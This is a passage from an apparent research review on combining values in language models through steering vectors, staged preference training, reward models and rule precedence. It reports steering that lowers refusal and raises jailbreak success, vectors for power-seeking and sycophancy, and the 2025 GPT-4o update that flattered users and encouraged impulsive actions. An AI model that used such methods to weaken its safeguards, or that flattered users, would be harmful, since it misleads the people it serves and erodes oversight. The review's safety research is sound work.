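Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They combined a vector for the language of the answer with a conciseness vector, a vector that made the model refuse less, or both. Each vector had length 1, and they added it at a layer and strength that had worked for it alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. They scored the results with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one aim fails.

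Across four models, steering for language and less refusal together scored higher on average than written instructions asking for the same things, as did steering for language, less refusal and conciseness together. Steering for language and conciseness generally scored lower than written instructions. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine best when they are close to perpendicular, because the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. Only two pairs were tested, so this is still a conjecture.

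These findings don't contradict the losses reported for writing styles. Kang and colleagues used instructions as their baseline, not each vector's score when used alone, so a combination could beat the baseline and still weaken both traits. Combinations that lowered refusal also had an easy baseline to beat, because the models often refused when instructed to comply with harmful requests. The attributes may matter too, since a model can write in German without becoming more or less concise, while sarcasm and a formal tone both affect its choice of words.

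Kang and colleagues always steered language at the earlier layer. Steering it at a later layer would have shown how much of the success depended on that order.

### Steering tokens

A developer can also steer from the prompt. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained special tokens that follow the user's question and replace instructions such as "Answer in Spanish". They trained only the tokens, not the model. They then used pairs of behaviours to train one more token to mean "and".

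The model reads tokens in sequence. To measure the effect of their order, Radevski and colleagues tested every order of each combination, took the largest difference in accuracy between any two orders, and averaged this over all combinations. They call this average *order variance*, although it is an average range, not a statistical variance. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every requirement.

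| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, two behaviours | Order variance, two behaviours | Accuracy, three behaviours | Order variance, three behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens alone | 62.1% | 25.3 | 33.2% | 55.8 |
| Tokens with the learned "and" | 76.9% | 5.3 | 59.5% | 25.5 |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 7.8 | 54.0% | 18.1 |
| Tokens, learned "and" and instructions | 76.3% | 4.4 | 62.9% | 15.2 |

The accuracy figures are for combinations that were not used to train the "and" token. With three behaviours, accuracy differed by an average of 56 percentage points between the best and worst orders of plain tokens. With written instructions, the difference was still 18 points, so a developer who lists several values in a prompt should test more than one order.

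Some of the rise from two behaviours to three comes from the way order effects are measured. Three behaviours can be ordered six ways instead of two, and the largest difference among six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two. If the scores for different orders varied like independent draws from one normal distribution, this range would grow about 2.2-fold. The figures for plain tokens and written instructions grew by about that much. The figure for the learned "and" grew almost fivefold, so the learned "and" seems to protect less against order effects when there is a third behaviour.

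Adding steering vectors avoided the order problem but performed far worse than the tokens. Summed vectors satisfied both requirements in only 1.6% of answers, even for pairs the "and" token had been trained on. The requirements were strict, program-checkable rules about length, format, sentence count and language. Neither result shows how well vectors or tokens would combine honesty with warmth.

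### Angles between harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied *attention heads*, units within each layer that determine which earlier words the model draws on. For each value, they trained a simple classifier on every head's activations and selected the 15% of heads that best separated good answers from bad ones. When a head was selected for two values, they measured the angle between the values' directions.

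| Pair of values | Average angle in four models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 64° to 72° | 0.44 to 0.31 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 79° to 84° | 0.19 to 0.11 |
| Harmlessness and honesty | 87° to 94° | 0.05 to −0.08 |

The concise and expert tones were by far the most opposed pair. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness pointed partly the same way, though people often describe these traits as rivals. An angle near 90° is weak evidence of a special relationship between traits, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

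Favourable angles between the vectors did not guarantee that every trait improved. When Ma and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward six values at once, honesty rose from 74% to 82% and helpfulness from 76% to 80% on one set of questions, but harmlessness fell from 70% to 66% on that set and from 66% to 60% on another. Each score comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points, so either fall alone could be noise, but harmlessness fell on both sets at all three steering strengths they tried. The harmlessness vector did not raise harmlessness in this model even when used alone, so it may have been too weak to offset the other vectors' side effects.

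### Side effects on values nobody meant to change

A steering vector can change values that have no vector of their own, as Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix showed for 67 behaviours. To look for such changes in safety-related behaviour, Siu and colleagues used five steering methods to try to reduce refusal, invented facts or bias in three small open-weight models. They measured the effects on 18 datasets.

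Social behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring certain brands, changed the most and worsened by up to 76%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the damage. Steering models away from inventing facts shifted their political leaning, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another, so even closely related values could conflict.

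By default, the researchers rejected any steering setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts too much. Dropping this filter often more than doubled these side effects. They also tried *conditional steering*, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that need it. For refusal, conditional steering worked as well as unfiltered steering and kept side effects close to the filtered level. It worked less well for bias, because prompts about bias look much like ordinary ones, so the vector often switched on when it wasn't needed.

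Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a larger effect on refusal. In *preventative steering*, developers add an unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning a model on data that shows the trait. The vector already supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The developers remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

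| Model | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, strongest vector | Hallucination, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Without the vector, the fine-tuned models scored between 89% and 100% for the trained traits. The hallucination vector therefore lowered hallucination by at most 30 points but lowered attack success by 39 to 85 points. Scores on a general knowledge test did not show this difference, changing by no more than 2.1 points as the researchers varied the strength.

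The change mostly improved safety, but the vector may only have undone damage from the training data. Without any vector, attacks succeeded much more often against models trained on hallucinations than against models trained on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. For Llama, the rates were 61% and 8%. Each result also comes from a single run.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. A developer who used only one of these tests could have concluded that the vector made the model less safe or safer, depending on the test.

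### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues designed the ORBIT method to reduce interference between traits. It splits the activations into a part that lies along the chosen traits' directions and a part that doesn't, and changes only the first. At each token, it finds the traits whose directions the activations point away from. It then rotates the first part, without changing its length, toward a mix of those directions, giving more weight to the ones the activations are least aligned with.

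Applying a separate rotation for each trait would generally make the result depend on the order of the rotations, just as turning a book forward and then sideways leaves it in a different position from turning it sideways and then forward. A single combined rotation avoids this because it steers all the traits in one step.

Rotation can't remove the conflict between opposed directions. If two directions have a cosine of c, no vector of length 1 can have a component greater than √((1 + c)/2) along both. For the concise and expert tones, that limit is 0.52, so the method can divide the steering evenly between them but can't give both full strength.

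On the smallest of three models, another model scored the target tones from 0 to 10:

| Tones steered at once | Unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
| Two | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

ORBIT beat the sum in every row, but by less than half a point. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the unsteered score rises even though every tone appears equally often in each row. The judge may have scored differently when it had more tones to rate.

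With three tones, the summed vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT on both larger models. ORBIT's results were more balanced, however, and it was the only method to stay above zero in all 18 settings on another of Ghasemi and colleagues' measures, which is positive only if every target trait improves. For three tones on the smallest model, it reached only +0.02. ORBIT also had little effect on general skills, but Siu and colleagues' results show that this does not guarantee that other values are unaffected.

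### Choosing layers while the model writes

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, let the layer used to steer each trait change from token to token. Their method compares recent activations with each trait's vector and adds the vector at the layer that currently seems most responsive to it. They steered two models toward and away from groups of three or four unwanted traits, including power-seeking and sycophancy. The score was the slope of trait expression against steering strength, so zero means steering had no effect.

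SYNC scored higher than both one merged vector and separate vectors at fixed layers in 21 of 28 comparisons, and its lead over both was statistically significant in 15 of those. For power-seeking in Llama, SYNC scored 0.365, separate vectors at fixed layers scored 0.216, and one merged vector scored 0.026. SYNC sometimes did much worse. In one test of sycophancy on Mistral, it scored −0.014, while fixed layers scored 0.299.

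Most of the improvement probably didn't come from switching layers. While the model reads the prompt, SYNC also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer. Wicaksana and colleagues found that a version that did this but kept the layers fixed afterwards achieved most of the gain. Switching layers added a significant improvement in only one of four comparisons.

Switching also makes order harder to test. If warmth enters before honesty at one token and after it at the next, the developer has no single order to compare with its reverse. Steering the prompt at fixed layers would be simpler to check and might work nearly as well.

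### Removing the part that weakens safety

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to repair the vector before using it. They searched for a direction r, of length 1, whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusal of harmful requests:

v_clean = v − (r · v)r

The search accepted a cleaned vector only if it kept most of its intended effect and did not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

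They steered three models toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking or self-awareness. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across seven kinds of attempt:

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
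| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction restored safety to about the unsteered level or better. Removing the standard refusal direction, which researchers find by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, helped much less. The cleaned vectors had, on average, 88% to 113% of their original effect, depending on the model. On a test of borderline but harmless requests, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

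The limit on false refusals was essential. In a test on Llama, false refusals rose 13 points above the unsteered level when Li and Kasneci dropped that limit, and 50 points when they dropped both limits. With both dropped, the model looked safe largely because it refused so much.

Removing flattery from the warmth vector in advance also avoids the order problem from the flattery example. The developer does this once, which leaves (0, 3), and then only adds vectors. The activations go from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so the model's own flattery stays at 4.

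Li and Kasneci steered one behaviour at a time and learned a separate direction to remove from each steering vector. If a developer cleans two vectors separately in this way, each may still contain the direction removed from the other, and adding them together could weaken safety again. For vectors that enter at the same layer, a developer could add them first and clean the sum, then test whether the model still refuses harmful requests with all the vectors active.

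## Training one model for several values in stages or together

A developer can also train the values into the model, so that no module has to edit answers while the chatbot runs. Each training stage then acts like an edit to the model's *policy*, the probability it gives each possible answer. One stage might make the model more helpful, and the next might make the resulting model more harmless.

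Training in stages resembles a chain of rewriters but differs in three ways. A rewriter receives the answer it will change, but a training stage receives only its own examples, so nothing in a harmlessness stage reinforces what the model learned about helpfulness. A stage can also change the answers to questions that none of its examples cover. Finally, to try the stages in another order, a developer usually has to train the model again.

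### How preference training works

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the policy π with a frozen copy, π_ref, saved at the start of the stage. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, then

h = log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − log(π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻))

The loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls as h rises, so training shifts probability from the rejected answer toward the preferred one.

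Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer 2% of the time and the rejected answer 4% of the time. If training raises the preferred answer's rate to 3% and leaves the other unchanged, then h = log(3/4) − log(2/4) = 0.41. That counts as progress, although the model still gives the rejected answer more often.

In theory, the order of DPO stages shouldn't matter. If people's choices depend on a fixed score r(y) for each answer, an ideal stage ends with a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). This is the kind of reweighting described earlier, so two ideal stages give the same policy in either order. Any order effect has to arise because real stages have limited data, stop early and store everything in the same weights.

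### Two values and two weights

The *gradient* of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the gradients for two values have a negative cosine, a small training step that improves one value makes the other worse.

In an invented example, a model has only two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. The helpfulness loss is (u − 1)² and the harmlessness loss is (u + v − 3)². Helpfulness training changes only u, while harmlessness training changes u and v equally. Each stage runs until its own loss reaches zero.

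| Training | u, v | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 1, 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training on harmlessness second pushes u from 1 to 2 and erases the entire gain in helpfulness. The reverse order does much less damage. The two values don't conflict, because u = 1 and v = 2 satisfy both losses. Training on both together finds that solution, and so does alternating between the two stages many times.

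Both losses fall as u rises from 0, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.71 at the start. It becomes −0.71 only after u passes 1, during the harmlessness stage, so checking the gradients at the start would not reveal the conflict.

### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. The second stage continued training the adapter from the first. They tested the model on held-out answer pairs. Accuracy was the share of these pairs with a positive h, measured against the original model, so 50% means no overall change.

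| Dataset and objective | This objective only | This one first, then the other | The other first, then this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
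| UltraFeedback, following instructions | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%, but harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% when the order was reversed. On UltraFeedback, training on the second objective improved the first in either order.

Most of the losses come from interference rather than from the order of training. Adding a second objective lowered accuracy by up to 10.7 points, while changing the order moved the final accuracy by at most 3.8 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness reached only 58.7% even when it was trained last, so swapping the stages would recover little of the loss. Some of the gaps between orders may also be noise, because the test sets had only 422 to 1,000 pairs, giving standard errors of up to 2.4 points, and Bhandari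 and colleagues list only one random seed.

A developer can get some warning that a second training stage will weaken the first objective by training on the second objective alone and measuring the first. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness to 41.1%. When the two were trained in stages, each objective fell if the other came second. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective alone raised the other to at least 84%, and neither order caused a drop.

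This check gives the right direction in six of the eight cases, all except coherence on HelpSteer2 and helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on the other objective alone left both at about 51%, but the same training lowered both by 9 to 10 points when it came second. So a stage that seems neutral toward a value can still erase what the model has learned about it.

### Why margin and accuracy can disagree

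Bhandari and colleagues also reported the *margin*, the average of βh over all test pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, even though accuracy fell by 9.9 points.

The average margin can rise while accuracy falls, because accuracy depends only on whether each pair's margin is positive, while the average also depends on its size. Suppose five pairs have margins of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 after the first stage. Their average is 0.6 and accuracy is 80%. If the next stage changes them to 8, 1, −1, −1 and −1, the average doubles to 1.2 but accuracy falls to 40%, so a developer who tracked only the average would report an improvement.

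The changes also varied across pairs. When harmlessness training came second on HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell most on the quarter of pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the better answer. On UltraFeedback, the corresponding quarter gained the most.

Bhandari and colleagues infer that a strong training signal helps a model retain a value through later stages. After harmlessness training, the harmlessness margin was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.9 on HH-RLHF, and harmlessness later fell only on HH-RLHF. Many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes harmlessness easy to learn.

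But the helpfulness data in the second stage may also have protected harmlessness by reinforcing it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, and most of the preferred answers in that data were benign. Repeating the experiment with fewer or subtler harmlessness pairs would help show how much the strength of the harmlessness signal matters.

The researchers also tested whether the objectives' gradients opposed each other during the second stage. The average cosines between them ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular even in runs with clear forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, or the lack of earlier examples, is a more likely cause of the forgetting than direct opposition. But as with steering vectors, a cosine near zero is weak evidence against conflict, since the adapter has 84 million weights.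 A slight conflict at each step could add up over hundreds of steps.

### When one reward model learns both values

Training on both values at once avoids order effects, but the values can still interfere with each other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, using six base models, three random seeds and three kinds of data: helpfulness, harmlessness, or both.

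The table shows how often the reward models gave the better answer the higher score:

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refusing unsafe XSTest prompts | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answering harmless XSTest prompts | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 51% | 44% | 50% |

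The models trained on both values often did worse than the specialists, mostly on refusing dangerous requests. A mixture with more harmlessness data might have reduced this gap. On the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models scored almost as well as the helpfulness specialists. The harmlessness specialists would be poor guides for a chatbot, since they favoured refusal for 94% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

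Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons they linked to the two values were the same, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons linked to only one value lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

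They also copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. On the harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activations tended to push the results in opposite directions, which suggests that the values compete for the same neurons. This pattern was almost absent on the helpfulness tests. Such competition could coexist with the nearly perpendicular gradients that Bhandari and colleagues found, because a few shared neurons might matter a lot but barely change a cosine computed over millions of weights.

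### Reducing one bias at a time

Work on social bias shows similar interference. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession. The methods removed directions from the activations, edited weights or added an instruction to the prompt. Each experiment used one method once, so the results show side effects but not order effects.

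Their score combines sensible language with a lack of stereotyping:

score = L · min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of examples in which the model preferred a relevant sentence to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it preferred a stereotype to its opposite. The best possible score is 100, reached when L is 100 and S is 50.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of 160 experiments. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score for race by 1.7 points and for profession by 3.2.

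The score can fall even when the model chooses fewer stereotypes. If a method reduces S from 60 to 55 and L from 90 to 75, the score falls from 72 to 67.5. Some of the measured spillover may therefore be general damage to the model's language.

Chand and colleagues suggest reducing biases one at a time, starting with those least connected to the others, but they didn't test this. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already compared orders for a hate-speech detector in *HateDebias*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to reduce bias related to users' age, country, ethnicity and gender, using all 24 possible orders. They measured how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups and averaged the result over the four attributes.

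This average bias ranged from 0.0274 (for the order age, gender, country, ethnicity) to 0.0642 (for country, ethnicity, gender, age). The paper's text gives the maximum as 0.0635, but its table lists 0.0642. Starting with country gave the worst average, 0.0503, compared with 0.0412 to 0.0418 for the other three starting points. Lin, Wu and colleagues suggest that the model later forgot how to avoid country bias.

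Forgetting can't explain the whole pattern. Age bias averaged 0.073 when age came last and 0.059 when it came first, even though a model should forget its last stage least. The researchers also used a fixed seed, so the results don't show how much of the difference between orders is due to chance. The less biased detectors tended to be less accurate, so a developer who chose the order with the least bias could end up with a less accurate detector. The six orders with accuracy below 82% had an average bias of 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the other 18.

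### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. One update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

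Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.6 points toward flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The interaction contrast for the scores is zero because the two shifts add up, but together they reverse which answer the training rewards.

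The update clearly made the model more sycophantic, but the explanation is still partly conjecture. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from models trained with each change left out in turn. It had reason to suspect the thumbs ratings, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

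The post-mortem gives firmer evidence about testing. OpenAI tested the combined update, and the results of its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so testing the changes together did not reveal the problem.

### Restricting what a later stage can change

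The simplest way to preserve what a model learned in an earlier stage is to mix some of that stage's examples into the next one, which is called *replay*. Lin, Wu and colleagues combined replay with a penalty on changes to the detector's internal representations. With the same debiasing method, the combination reduced average bias from 0.061 to 0.044, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.9%.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, instead restrict the directions in which a later stage can change the weights. After harmlessness training, their method splits the weight update into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much they contributed. The next stage may use only low-ranked directions. If these form the columns of a matrix U and G is the gradient for the new value, the method replaces G with

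U Uᵀ G

The method removes every part of the gradient outside the permitted directions. It decides how many directions to permit by artificially strengthening more and more of them and checking how much harmlessness declines. By default, the model must keep at least two thirds of its original reward on harmlessness examples.

In one test with Llama-3, adding the restriction to DPO raised the share of harmless answers from 71.2% to 93.8% and the share of helpfulness comparisons the model won from 60.2% to 65.7%.

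The paper's results don't support its description of the separate directions as "non-interfering". Harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as the researchers increased the number of permitted directions from 12 to 26. The paper's guarantee also assumes that the slope of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. Even if that holds, the printed bound limits how much the safety score can rise, but a safety guarantee should limit how much it can fall.

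Perpendicular updates may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the second-stage changes from ordinary DPO were almost perpendicular to the first-stage adapter, but the model still forgot its first-stage training. OrthAlign's condition is stricter because it applies to each weight matrix separately.

Order still mattered with OrthAlign:

| Order | Harmless answers | Helpfulness wins | Average |
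|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

Harmlessness scored 4.6 points higher when it was trained last, and helpfulness scored 9.3 points higher when it was. Lin, Xu and colleagues still conclude that the method is robust to training order, because the average scores were similar. But a hospital that needed at least 90% harmless answers could accept only the second order.

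### Separate output heads

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a model for all the values at once but give each value its own *output head*, the last layer, which turns activations into word probabilities. A helpfulness example trains the helpfulness head and the layers that all the heads share. When the model answers, the operator can use one head or average the heads' raw scores with chosen weights. The order in which the heads are averaged doesn't change the result, and the operator can change the weights without retraining.

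Shen and colleagues also tested the method on data where the helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed about which answer was better. Trained reward models scored the results:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head, all data pooled | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Separate models, merged | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
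| Average of both heads | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling the data made the model much worse than before training. Contradictory labels alone don't explain this. If the data contains the same pair once with each label, the combined loss is −log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh), which is lowest at h = 0, so the model should keep its original preference between the two answers. But DPO controls only the relative probabilities of the two answers, so both could have become less likely while other, worse answers became more likely.

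Separate heads avoided the collapse, but so did merging separately trained models, with almost the same scores. The two heads also differed by no more than 0.015 on either measure, so most of the learning probably took place in the shared layers, where values can still interfere.

Averaging the heads helped more on maths problems than on tutoring conversations. On maths problems, it raised the score for engaging explanations from 0.716, with a single head, to 0.873, while accuracy stayed at about 72.5%. On tutoring conversations, engagement rose only from 0.446 to 0.451, and accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.9%. Using two heads instead of one increased answer time by 13% and memory use by 7%.

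## Deciding which value prevails when no answer satisfies all

Better modules and a better run order can't remove a value conflict. If no available answer passes every check, the final answer has to compromise one value. Unless the developer chooses which one, it will depend on how the stack happens to be built.

### Testing for a value conflict

If one answer passes every module, the values are compatible for that prompt, and the failure must come from interference between modules or from their order. A fair search for such an answer includes drafts from a model that knows all the requirements, drafts that went through the modules in different orders, and at least one answer written by a person. Every check must run on the same final text.

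Failing to find a draft that passes every check is evidence, but not proof, that no such answer exists. If a share p of the model's drafts would pass, the chance that n independent drafts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 failures, p is probably below 3%, because a higher share would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. But a person might still write an answer that the model almost never produces. We can prove that no answer exists only when the rules are exact, as when 2,040 characters had to fit into a 2,000-character message.

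A long search can also end with a bad draft that passes the checks by mistake. If the checks wrongly pass 1% of bad drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 bad drafts will pass, so a person should read the selected draft.

Whether two values conflict depends on the prompt. Shen and colleagues gave each value its own output head and compared the heads' answers to two questions, one of which asked how to scan files automatically for credit card numbers. The helpfulness head's answer was a usable script, but it had a faulty installation step and displayed the card numbers it found. The honesty head's answer recorded only where the files were and included a warning against storing the numbers. Averaging the heads produced an answer that was both clear and sound, so the two values reinforced each other.

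The other user asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer included speculation about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty head's answer contained only what the source passage stated. Here a more satisfying answer required claims that the passage didn't support.

Across the test set, helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.715, yet they disagreed in 24.2% of samples. That figure overstates how often no answer can satisfy both values, because two values can rank a given pair of answers differently while a third answer does well on both.

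Prompts that researchers write to force a choice between two values often fail to do so. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a judge scored each response from 0 to 100 separately on two competing values. For six pairs of protective values, the scores differed by 15 points or more in only 45.6% of 21,600 responses. The other responses served both values about equally well or equally badly. A developer should therefore score each value separately before concluding that a prompt forces a choice.

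### The priority hidden in run order

When modules rewrite an answer in sequence, the last module's value prevails by default because no later module can restore what it removed. Putting the tone rewriter last ranks warmth above accuracy wherever the two conflict, even if the developer put it there only because it was the newest module. MARA's planner chooses the module order for each question, so it also implicitly chooses which values take priority.

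Numbered rules can also hide which value takes priority. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) describe a rule engine for company AI systems that can decide to deny, allow or "approve", which means waiting for a person's approval. Under the formal rules, the highest priority number wins, and ties go to deny first, then approve, then allow. An "allow" rule with priority 200 would therefore override a "deny" rule with priority 100. But elsewhere they state that deny wins whenever both match. A developer can test which version an engine follows by giving it contradictory rules like these.

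The same approach works for rewriters. The developer runs prompts where two values conflict, records which value loses in each order of the rewriters, and decides whether the resulting priority is right.

### Three answers and three rules

In an invented example, a patient asks the hospital's chatbot why her dose has changed, and the reply will appear on a shared ward screen. The system has three drafts. Draft A does little more than tell her to ask a nurse. Draft B explains everything kindly but names her diagnosis. Draft C curtly gives the new dose and the reason for the change, without naming the diagnosis. The accuracy score counts missing facts as errors.

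| Draft | Privacy | Accuracy | Warmth | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

*Strict precedence* ranks the values and uses a lower-ranked value only to break ties. With privacy ranked first, it selects answer A. A *weighted sum* with weights of 0.4 for privacy, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth selects B. A *minimum threshold* of 0.85 for both privacy and accuracy leaves only C.

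Each rule has a weakness. Strict precedence would still choose A if A's privacy score were only 0.91, so a difference of 0.01 in privacy would outweigh one of 0.30 in accuracy. The weighted sum is sensitive to the weights, and changing them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 makes C the winner. Raising the privacy threshold to 0.95 rules out every draft, because A is the only one private enough and it fails on accuracy.

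These values do not conflict here, however. Adding "I know a change like this can be worrying" to draft C might raise its warmth to 0.80 without changing its other scores. Its weighted sum would then be 0.88, the highest of any draft, and it would also meet both thresholds. Looking for such an answer should come before any argument about which value matters more.

### Strict precedence between actions

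Most rule engines apply precedence to actions instead of values. In *Tether* (2026), a system that monitors AI agents, a single matching rule that denies an action stops it, even if other rules permit it. As with the checkpoint that Millstone and colleagues built, the order of the rules can't affect the decision, and nobody has to choose weights.

When some modules can edit, the usual ranking puts deny first, then transform, then allow. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this ranking in a system that checks what an AI agent is about to send to a website. One component reads the site's privacy policy and proposes an action. Another looks for restrictions in the user's instruction, and the system takes the stricter of the two actions. An instruction to send a question without the user's phone number leads to "transform", so the system can't send the message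 unchanged even if the site's policy seems harmless. An instruction not to send the message leads to "deny".

When two modules both request a transformation, the ranking alone doesn't determine what the new text should contain, so the system merges the lists of details to remove. If the user asks to leave out something that the task seems to need, the system leaves it out.

The researchers tested the system on 579 constructed requests. A result counted as a success if the system took the right action, removed the private details and kept the required phrases.

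| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.5% |
| User restrictions found but left out of the decision | 93.6% |
| One model call that decides and rewrites | 88.5% |

The second row is the best test of the precedence rule, because only the method of combining the two decisions changed. The gain of about 3 points is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. On PrivacyLens, a public benchmark, the full system produced a helpful action without a leak in 66.4% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the single call. Its advantage may therefore be smaller on requests that the researchers didn't write themselves.

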